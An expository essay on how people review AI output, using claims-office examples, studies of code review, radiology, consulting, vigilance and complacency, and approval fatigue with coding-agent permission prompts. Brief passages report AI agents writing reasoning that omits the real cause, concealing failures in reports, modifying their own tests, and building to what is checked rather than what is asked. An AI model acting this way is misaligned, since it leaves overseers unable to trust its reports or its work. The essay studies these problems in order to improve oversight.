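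The company met the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI tools, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and attributed a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI. Little of this increase came at the announcement. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools, then kept growing with use. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so smaller pull requests do not explain the higher count.

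Total volume grew 3.1 times, because there were also more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. In the claims office, doubling the load from six cases an hour would leave the reviewer with no slack. At this company, all the effects of an overloaded queue appeared together.

| | Before the increase | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
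| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number that each reviewer approved without comment doubled. This suggests that the company had a roughly fixed amount of careful human review and spread it over more and more code, although reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without commenting. He and colleagues recorded elapsed time and comments, but not how long anyone spent reading.

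Delays followed the same course. He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of merged pull requests went from first commit to merge. It peaked at about 66 hours, then fell in 2026 because more pull requests were merged without a written human comment. For those that did receive one, it peaked at about 114 hours and then remained at around 73, compared with 63 before the increase. A manager who watched only the overall figure might have concluded that reviewers had caught up.

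The company's quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total. Once the researchers adjusted for each author's workload, authors were no more likely than usual to open a bug fix after merging a pull request labelled as AI-written. If human review had been catching many serious defects, its decline would probably have caused visible problems within weeks.

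But these measures are weak. A high merge rate means little when reviewers have become more lenient. Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and people were reading less of the code. The data do not include outages, customers' bug reports or later maintenance costs, so He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the productivity gain is uncertain. The evidence on review is weaker still, because it is one company's trend over time, with no comparison firm. That company paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were concentrated.

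Public software projects show a different trend. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. But the developer who launched an agent is often the only person who examines its work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Claims offices would have the same problem if a handler set an agent to work on a claim and then approved the result.

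*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites evidence of a review bottleneck in software development. In usage data from more than 10,000 developers, merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%, but the organisations delivered no more than before. These figures are second-hand, because the paper reviews other people's work, and it classes industry reports like this one as supplementary evidence.

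### What reviewers report

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers at a large multinational software company how AI-assisted coding had affected them. They interviewed 24 developers, most with very heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others. Among those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said easier. Reviewing left 56% feeling more drained than before, while 24% disagreed. Almost half said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee said of developers waiting for a review, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

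Reviewers had more changes to interpret, and the time per change rose too. They used to decide how closely to read partly by who had written the code, and they relaxed with colleagues whose work was usually sound. They can't do that when they don't know how much of the code the colleague has read. Interpretation also took longer when authors couldn't explain their own changes, or passed a reviewer's comments straight to an agent and returned whatever it produced.

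Using AI themselves did not clearly help reviewers keep up. Most survey respondents thought it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty with volume than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that heavily loaded reviewers turn to AI, and Newman and colleagues don't claim that AI use causes the difficulty. Only about 9% of the people they emailed responded, and those under strain may have been more inclined to respond.

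Shallower review can also be read more favourably. In the same survey, 71% of respondents said their reviewing had moved towards larger questions, such as design and whether a change was needed at all. If automated checks catch the small errors, people can sensibly skip the line-by-line reading. But the doubled load makes this shift hard to judge, because reviewers may concentrate on design by choice or because they have time for nothing else.

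### Whether slow review is the fault

Some firms have concluded that human review is the problem and should be removed. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, a software company that forbids human review of code in its instructions to its agents, and researchers who have announced the end of code review. According to Agarwal and colleagues, others want AI reviewers to replace human ones, or agents to check their own work as they go.

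The argument is stronger when delay costs money. In the earlier calculation, a review that fixed 40 errors and spoiled 30 right answers in 1,000 claims gained the insurer $5,000. Suppose the insurer also pays $3 to hire drying equipment for each hour a customer waits. At six arrivals an hour, waiting costs the insurer $500 per 1,000 claims. At 11.4 arrivals an hour, it costs $5,000, which wipes out the gain even though the reviewer is as good as before. Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied also lends the critics some support. About half of its pull requests received only a silent approval before the mandate, and review decreased afterwards without a visible jump in reverts.

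This view suits software unusually well, because automated tests catch many faults and a developer can often undo a bad change. An insurer, by contrast, has no test that reveals whether a stain came from a burst pipe. At Knight, having a second technician compare the eight servers would have delayed the installation slightly, and the SEC thought such a check could have averted the whole episode. Once the router was trading, however, people were too slow to help much, and their intervention made matters worse. The critics are right about review while a fast system is already acting, but much less convincing about review beforehand.

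They also tend to count only the defects that review finds. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of respondents said reviewing now felt less like a chance to mentor authors, and one interviewee hesitated to automate his reviews because they were his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. A firm that removes review loses that knowledge unless it gets it some other way.

Before a firm cuts approvals given without comment, it should find out how many followed a proper reading, for instance by asking a sample of reviewers to explain what they had just approved. These approvals look like the easiest part of review to cut because they add delay and leave no comments to learn from.

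## Judging proposals whose basis people cannot model

Some reviewers could not explain what they had approved even with all day to read it. Suppose the claims system proposes paying $4,000 for a stained floor. It may give the amount without any reasons. An AI agent might instead attach a 40-page record of every document it opened and every rule it applied. Or the proposal might cite only the failed joint mentioned in the plumber's invoice, when the amount was actually based on what the insurer usually pays in that postcode.

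The reasoning can be hidden, it can be visible but too long to follow, or the stated reasons can differ from what produced the output. A supplier can sometimes reveal hidden reasoning, and someone can shorten a long record, but neither helps when the stated reason isn't the real one. The reviewer would look up the invoice, find the failed joint and approve the proposed amount, without learning that the system would have proposed the same amount for a slow leak next door.

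Coding agents show how quickly a visible record becomes too long. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On average, each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, about ten minutes' reading. Users who seemed expert in the task got about 3,200 words per instruction and novices about 600, so the people best able to judge the output also had the most to read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used such agents at work. Most never sought out an agent's reasoning.

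People who read an agent's reasoning may still not learn why it acted. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents can give reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions, and reports that conceal failures. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch between reasoning and real cause in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old and their successors may do better, but someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell when it leaves out the real cause.

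### Knowing where a system fails

A reviewer can do much of her job without understanding the basis of a proposal. An insurance assessor may not know how a plumber recognises a failed joint, but she knows that he is reliable about pipes and guesses about wiring, so she asks somebody else about wiring. She is using a mental model, a working idea of how a person or system behaves, to predict what it will do and where it will fail. Her model is enough for deciding when to accept a proposal, but not for telling a customer why the insurer refused her claim.

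Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. An example in round numbers shows why knowing this boundary can matter more than the system's accuracy. Suppose the old claims system gets 90% of claims right and always fails on the other 10%, which are all floors with heating underneath. The reviewer knows this, so she accepts the system's answer on ordinary floors and handles the heated ones herself, getting 90% of those right:

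Team accuracy = (90% × 100%) + (10% × 90%) = 99%

The supplier then installs a new system that gets 95% of claims right, but its errors are scattered and nobody can predict them, so the reviewer has no reason to rework one claim rather than another. If she accepts everything, the office also gets 95% right. That is five times as many errors as the office made before, even though the new system makes half as many as the old one. Reworking claims at random would add slightly more errors, because she is right less often than the system.

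The result depends on where the errors fall and whether the reviewer knows where they fall. In each row below, she correctly judges 90% of the claims she handles.

| Errors the system makes in 1,000 claims | What the reviewer does | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100, all on heated floors | Handles heated floors | 990 |
| 50, scattered | Accepts everything | 950 |
| 50, scattered | Still handles the 100 heated floors | 945 |
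| 50, on every cork floor and nowhere else | Still handles the 100 heated floors | 940 |
| 50, on every cork floor and nowhere else | Handles cork floors instead | 995 |
| 50, of which 40 are among 100 claims with conflicting documents | Handles those 100 claims | 980 |

An update that moves the errors from heated floors to cork ones does harm until the reviewer notices, but then the office is better off than it ever was. She doesn't need to know the exact pattern of errors. Conflicting documents are only a rough sign of trouble, but using them as a guide still brings the total to 980. A system with unpredictable errors would have to get 99% of claims right by itself to match the original arrangement, and her review would then add little.

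Bansal and colleagues tested whether people learn when an AI's advice tends to be wrong. They paid online workers to inspect objects on an imaginary assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice lost 16, and pressing a button to get the true answer earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice would also have earned nothing on average, and players could make money only by learning when it failed. Players gradually learned this. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first distrusted the red ones, then the blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to work out that colour made no difference. Players earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features than when it failed on two, and generally earned less when the objects had more visible features.

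*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) tested the effect of updating the AI, Marvin. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players earned more if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, they earned less than players who kept the less accurate version, because they had to relearn the pattern of its errors.

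The game involved little besides learning the pattern of Marvin's failures. These followed a simple rule, and players found out at once whether they had been right. A claims reviewer may wait months for a dispute to expose a mistake, and many mistakes are never found. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error, so it is still uncertain how well people learn the less regular failures of a language model.

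An office can at least find out whether an update has changed which cases the system gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They tested updates on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The new models were more accurate in every test, but their compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. These were drastic updates, because the old models had learned from 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000. Penalising new errors during training made the updates more compatible and, up to a point, reduced accuracy only a little. An insurer that buys its system can't retrain it, but it can run both versions on the same closed claims and list those that only the new one gets wrong.

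To do that, it has to know that the version has changed. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that another team had set up the agent and probably chosen the model too.

### Doctors and consultants

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how experts respond to unexplained AI results that conflict with their own judgment. For ten months from January 2019, they observed radiologists in a large American teaching hospital. Three departments used AI tools, one to find lung cancer, another to find breast cancer and the third to estimate the age of children's bones. The doctors formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result. In most cases the two differed, and the doctors had no way to ask why.

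The lung specialists treated each mark on a scan as a claim to investigate. They zoomed in on the spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's older scans. One doctor accepted two of three unexpected marks and overruled the third. The breast specialists, who averaged less than three minutes per case, glanced at the marks and usually dismissed them. The bone specialists received an age, such as 11 years and 8 months, but their textbook had only one reference image for each year. They could only look again at the same X-ray, and they rarely changed their minds.

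The lung specialists knew no more about their tool's reasoning than the breast and bone specialists did. But they had detailed images to check its answers against, believed it detected things they missed, and were willing to spend the time. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when experts don't question an AI's answers, the arrangement is much closer to automation than it appears. That argument fits experts who accept every answer better than it fits the breast and bone specialists, who mostly ignored the tool and decided much as they would have without it.

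The researchers could not compare the diagnoses with patients' later health, so nobody knows whether the lung specialists' extra work made them more accurate. They studied only three departments in one hospital, so they also could not separate the effect of time pressure from that of better images. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a later editorial in which Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar call for clearly dividing work between AI systems and radiologists instead of combining the two.

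Two of the hospital's departments mostly ignored their tools, but management consultants in a well-known experiment trusted theirs too much. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work of much higher quality. The experiment also included a task designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, a recommendation about a company's brands in which interview notes changed how the spreadsheet should be read. About 84% of consultants working without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. Consultants who used GPT-4 after a short training in it did worse than those who used it without training.

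This result is out of date as a measure of AI's abilities, because GPT-4 is several generations old. It also doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants, since the researchers picked the task for its difficulty. But both kinds of task looked like ordinary consulting work, so the consultants had no obvious cue for when to doubt the answer. Graders rated the AI-assisted recommendations higher for quality even when the conclusion was wrong, which suggests that a manager reading them would have had no cue either.

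### Taking the plan or the tests as proof

A radiologist's tool produces a mark or a number, but a coding agent also takes many actions that the developer has to judge. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 had come up with shortcuts for judging these actions.

Several developers took the agent's plan as an account of what it had done. They had often drafted the plan with the agent, and they judged the result by how good the plan seemed. One cared only about the plan and the outcome, not what the agent did in between. Judging by the plan can miss much of what the agent decides. In Anthropic's session data, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it, so a plan mostly contains the decisions people already know about. Another developer described agents that made an important technical decision, lost track of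 it hours later and decided differently elsewhere in the same project.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Reading test results is far quicker than reading code, and one developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. This position is reasonable. Like the lung specialists, the developer checks the answer without knowing how the agent reached it.

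Judging an agent's code by tests depends on the tests being independent of the agent. When the same agent writes the code and the tests, it can misread the request in the same way in both, and the tests will pass. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns that agents may also modify their own tests. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one practitioner recommends asking the model for tests after every feature but concedes that "AI generally is bad at writing good tests".

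Independent tests have a different weakness. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents built a software library to match an existing one. The agents learned the names of the tests they had failed but never saw their contents. After running 222 such tests and auditing the library separately, the researchers concluded that agents deliver what people check instead of what people ask for. Similarly, if the insurer checks that every refusal in the claims office cites a clause of the policy, it could get refusals citing clauses that don't apply.

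Some developers skimmed the agent's summary and a few files for anything that looked wrong. Others trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One of them shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month before. This developer admitted to being no judge of Go, then said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Reading every line doesn't guarantee a real review, because a reader who doesn't know what a mistake would look like can still miss it.

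Each of these shortcuts amounts to a simple mental model, such as "the agent is right when the tests pass". A firm can test such a model by having an independent reviewer closely examine a sample of changes that passed and count the faults. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, but don't report how often each one let a mistake through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, and the shortcuts may be riskier on longer ones.

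*Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 developers experienced in using AI. Their most common worry, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment that supports the second worry. Coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code, and most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent.

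Anthropic's report is more encouraging and suggests that people who understand the problem can direct an agent well even if they don't program for a living. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The user's grasp of the task made a bigger difference. Across all sessions with a clear goal, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, while users with intermediate knowledge or better did so 28% to 33% of the time. But Anthropic sells the agent, and an AI model judged the sessions. Verified success required hard evidence such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's own confirmation, so a session in which a developer wrongly trusted a passing test could count as a success.

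### Whether explanations solve the problem

One response is that systems' recommendations should come with explanations. *Critical Engagement* (2025) makes this case for medicine, arguing that doctors who understand how a model reached its recommendation can use that understanding to reconsider their own judgement, and that doing so improves their practice. Experiments on whether people use explanations in this way have had mixed results.

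*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the advice than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

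In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. A good mental model of a system therefore has to include its failures as well as its usual behaviour. A reviewer may know that the claims system prices floors by area and still not notice that it failed to measure the half of this floor that is under kitchen units.

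*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Larger rewards for right answers also reduced overreliance. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

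Dhanorkar and colleagues cite work in which counterfactual explanations improved people's decisions. These explanations state what would have had to be different for the system to give another answer. They also cite evidence that people rely less on a model's wrong answers when its output includes statements of uncertainty. Another source they cite warns that people can misread explanations because of their own biases or superficial features.

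Most of these results make sense if an explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than working out the answer. For example, a proposed route through a maze is easier to check than to find. A claims reviewer who reads "there are faint rings at the lower left of the second photograph" can look for them in seconds. "The damage is consistent with gradual exposure to moisture" sounds like a reason but gives her nothing to check, so it is more likely to win her agreement than to improve her judgement.

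The reviewer also needs time and a motive to check. The hospital's breast specialists dismissed most of their tool's marks, even though it marked exact locations, as the lung specialists' tool did. A method existed for showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the bone-age tool's estimate, but the hospital's version didn't include it. Lebovitz and colleagues recommend such features, but they expect the features to make it possible for doctors to engage with a tool's answers, not to guarantee that doctors will.

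Even an explanation that is true and easy to check covers only what the system took into account. If the system missed the rings in the photograph, its explanation will cite the invoice, and a reviewer who checks it will find that the invoice does mention a failed joint.

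## Checking a system that is nearly always right

The reviewer can only notice rings that the system missed by opening the photographs herself. If the system gets one claim in 200 wrong, she will go through about 200 sets of photographs for every mistake there is to find. People in her position tend to check less, and less well, for three reasons. Their attention declines over a long stretch of checking. Even when rested, people also miss things that rarely turn up. And they may come to feel that a check that almost never finds anything isn't worth the effort.

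An office needs to know which of these problems it has, because fixing one may not fix the others. A break can restore a tired reviewer's attention, but errors will be just as rare afterwards and each check will take just as long.

### Attention over a long watch

Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began laboratory research on it in the 1940s at the request of the Royal Air Force. In his best-known task, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Bainbridge cited this kind of research.

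*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, presents results from three laboratories where about 30 signals appeared per hour. In one, people detected about 85% of the signals at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to just above 50%. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a manager's email asking reviewers to concentrate after they miss errors probably won't help.

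Researchers still disagree about why people monitoring a system miss more signals over time. They may become worse at telling signals from everything else, want more evidence before reporting one, or stop looking. False alarms help separate the first two explanations, because people who want more evidence raise fewer of them, while people who have become worse at recognising signals have no reason to. Two papers published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions, one that people had become more cautious and the other that they had become worse at discriminating. *The vigilance decrement* points out that someone who looks away for part of a watch reports nothing during that time, so their record resembles a mixture of greater caution and poorer discrimination.

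If a reviewer in the claims office misses more of the system's errors in the afternoon and also overturns fewer of its correct answers, she is overriding it less often whether it is right or wrong. Her ability to read photographs probably hasn't declined, and a refresher course in reading them won't help.

Vigilance experiments probably exaggerate the problem for most offices. The pointer's double step is over in a moment, while a claim stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it, so she can take a break first. The experiments more closely match the work of someone who supervises a running agent and has to answer its requests as they come.

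### Errors too rare to expect

People miss rare things even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that imitated X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) suggests that people who rarely see a target usually want more evidence before they report one, and give up sooner on images where they have found nothing. In baggage screening, this saves a lot of time when almost every bag is harmless, but the one bag with a tool in it also gets a shorter search.

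Researchers disagree about how serious the effect is. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people adapt to rare targets by answering too fast, and that letting them correct their answers readily reduces misses. But in later experiments with realistic luggage images, allowing corrections did not remove the effect. An "undo" button in the claims office would help a reviewer who pressed "approve" and then realised what she had seen, but not one who never saw the rings.

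How well people spot a target depends on how often that kind of target appears, as well as how often there is any target at all. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched bags for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the rarest ones. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, compared this with breast screening, where about one case in 100 has cancer but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer.

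The same thing can happen with an AI system whose overall error rate isn't especially low. Suppose the claims system gets 5% of claims wrong, in 40 equally common ways. Each kind of error then appears in 0.125% of claims, so all 40 would be among the rarest items in the game. A reviewer who has learned to spot some of these errors may never have seen most of the others.

The game is an imperfect guide because its players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. A claims reviewer also has an advantage, because ringing the plumber can expose several kinds of error at once, so she doesn't need to recognise each kind separately.

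### Complacency in a flight simulation

Pilots and accident investigators had long suspected that crews stopped checking automation that usually worked. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how this affected performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The participants had to catch any faults the system missed.

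For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose system's reliability changed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 people in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The system corrected 14 of them at its high reliability level and nine at its low level, and a person had ten seconds to catch each of the rest. The group with changing reliability was soon catching more than 80% of these failures. The group with constant reliability kept catching a low percentage, and the rate did not differ significantly whether the system left them two faults every ten minutes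 or seven. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up with the other group.

The participants were apparently giving their attention to the two tasks they had to do by hand. The researchers had encouraged this by telling them to focus on those tasks, but had also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Tiredness doesn't explain the result well, because when people had only the gauges to watch for half an hour, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Nor does rarity, because there were seven failures in ten minutes.

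The researchers' explanation was that people make up their minds early about a system that always behaves the same way, and don't reconsider. If participants had been weighing effort against results, those with seven failures to catch should have watched the gauges more closely than those with two. The experiment found no sign of this, but those two groups had only a handful of people each, so it could have missed a real difference.

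A reviewer's working conditions are closer to the simulation with all three tasks than to the one with only the gauges. She usually also has letters to write and calls to return, which draw her attention in a way that an unnoticed error does not. Her catch rate in a quiet training session may therefore be a poor guide to her catch rate on a busy day. An office could test this by comparing catch rates on days when she only reviews with those on days when she also has other work.

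### When a check is worth making

Even a reviewer who stays alert, and who keeps an open mind about the system, has to decide how much effort each claim deserves. A careful check pays if

Error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the check

Suppose an undetected error costs the insurer $5,000, a careful check catches 80% of errors, and each check costs $20 of the reviewer's time. The insurer saves money by checking when the error rate is above 20 / (0.8 × 5,000), or 0.5%.

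The reviewer may see it differently because she doesn't pay the $5,000. For her, an error might mean a smaller bonus, an awkward conversation or an afternoon of rework. She may also bear the whole cost of the check, say because her manager counts the claims she closes. If she does, and bears only a tenth of the loss, checking is worthwhile for her only when the error rate is above 20 / (0.8 × 500), or 5%.

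| System's error rate | Insurer's gain from one careful check | Reviewer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $380 | $20 |
| 5% | $180 | $0 |
| 2% | $60 | −$12 |
| 0.5% | $0 | −$18 |
| 0.1% | −$16 | −$19.60 |

Between 0.5% and 5%, the insurer wants her to check, but she has good reason not to, because she bears a larger share of the cost of checking than of the loss. This is true even if she is diligent and careful. If the insurer gave her enough time that a check took only $2 worth of effort, her threshold would fall to 0.5%, matching the insurer's. Raising her stake in the result should have a similar effect, as larger rewards did in the maze experiments.

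The insurer's threshold rises from 0.5% to about 1.1% if the reviewer also overturns 0.5% of the correct answers, at a cost of $5,000 each. The calculation also assumes that she knows the system's error rate. At five minutes a claim, with a 0.5% error rate and an 80% catch rate, she would find one mistake in about 21 hours of careful review. If her catch rate dropped to 10%, she would find one in about 170 hours, but she couldn't tell from a long run without a catch whether the system had been right or she had been missing mistakes.

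A more accurate system can leave an office with more errors if reviewers check its work less carefully. A system that gets 2% of 10,000 claims wrong makes 200 errors. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 40 remain. A replacement that gets only 0.5% wrong makes 50 errors, but if reviewers just glance at the claims and catch 10% of the errors, 45 remain.

With the new system, the office does worse only if the catch rate drops below 20%, which leaves more than 40 errors. If the system's error rate fell below 0.4%, fewer than 40 errors would remain even if nobody checked. The risky period is when a system is accurate enough that people stop checking it but still makes enough errors that they should.

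Accepting more errors can save money. Careful review of 10,000 claims costs an insurer $200,000, and the 40 errors left over cost another $200,000. If reviewers only glance at each claim, at $1 per glance, review costs $10,000 and errors cost $225,000, so the insurer saves $165,000. But if it keeps paying the same reviewers for the same hours while they only glance at the claims, it spends $425,000, the highest of the three totals. This is hard to spot because the reviewers are still at their desks and the approvals keep arriving.

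Checking is worthwhile at much lower error rates when more is at stake. If an error would cost $500,000, a $20 check is worthwhile even when the system is wrong only once in 20,000 such cases.

### Whether a firm should want a weaker AI

If people stop making an effort when an AI is very good, a firm might be better off with a worse one. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans made this argument with an economic model in 2020. In the model, a firm gives the final decision to either a person or an AI. The AI follows the firm's aims more closely than the person, who has preferences of her own. But the person can, with effort, find out facts that affect which option is best.

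If the AI has the final say, an employee puts effort into gathering information only to the extent that her findings might change the decision, and the more reliable the AI is, the less often they will. A firm that needs her knowledge may therefore prefer to let her decide, even though she won't always choose what it would have chosen. It may also spend less on making the AI reliable, or accept a biased one. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) quotes Athey's view that "organizations need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs.

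Buying the weaker system makes sense only if the firm has no cheaper way to get reviewers to make the effort. In the example above, reviewers who still caught 80% of the better system's errors would miss only ten errors in 10,000 claims, far fewer than with the weaker system. An insurer that could achieve this by paying a bonus or giving reviewers more time would have no reason to buy the weaker system. The argument also depends on reviewers being able to find information that the AI doesn't have.

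In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also worked on the experiment with consultants, tests a simpler version of a similar idea. He assumes that a person can either follow the AI's advice or do the work herself, in which case she is always right. Suppose she would accept up to about a 10% chance of being wrong to avoid the work. If the advice leaves her 85% sure, she does the work and is right. If better advice leaves her 95% sure, she follows it and is wrong one time in 20. She would make no mistakes with a useless AI, because she would always do the work, or with a perfect one, because its advice would always be right. She makes mistakes when the AI is good enough for her to follow but still sometimes wrong.

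In reality nobody is right every time, however hard they work. Dell'Acqua accepts this and expects that in a more realistic model, accuracy would still dip in the middle and end higher than it started. He assumed otherwise to keep the mathematics simple, but the assumption affects the conclusions. For example, it implies that people who underrate an AI always decide at least as well as people who judge it correctly, which can't be true if the AI is better than they are.

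He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to decide whom to interview on mathematical ability alone. He knew the right answers because he had constructed the applications from an international survey that tested people's skills. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had AI advice that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew which. They got feedback on only the first 12 applications, eight of which came with the AI's advice. Recruiters earned an average of about $40 for an hour's work, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

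Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate spent less time and effort on the applications than those given one that was 75% accurate, and were more likely to follow its advice automatically. They also assessed the applications less accurately. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

The difference in accuracy is small, and its meaning is open to dispute. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimated each group's accuracy from the paper's regression results.

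| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74.4% |

Collins notes that recruiters with the weaker AI barely improved on its answers, while those with the better AI made its answers much worse. The second group's accuracy was more than ten percentage points below the AI's, so they must have overruled at least one recommendation in ten, usually wrongly. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

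He also doubts that the accuracy gap between the two groups would replicate. It was barely statistically significant, and only on a measure that took the recruiters' confidence into account. The descriptions of the two AIs also differed slightly in wording as well as in the percentage (one had performed "very well" and the other "well", for example), so it isn't clear what the recruiters were reacting to. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

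The recruiters seem to have worked less with the better AI, but the experiment gives companies little reason to buy the worse one. The recruiters also had few ways to improve on the AI's advice, because a résumé contains limited information about mathematical ability and they could not test the applicants.

### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents require far more approvals than a claims system does. In manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before running any command that could change something, and a long session can contain dozens or hundreds of prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

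Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom an outside research firm recruited to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

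Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

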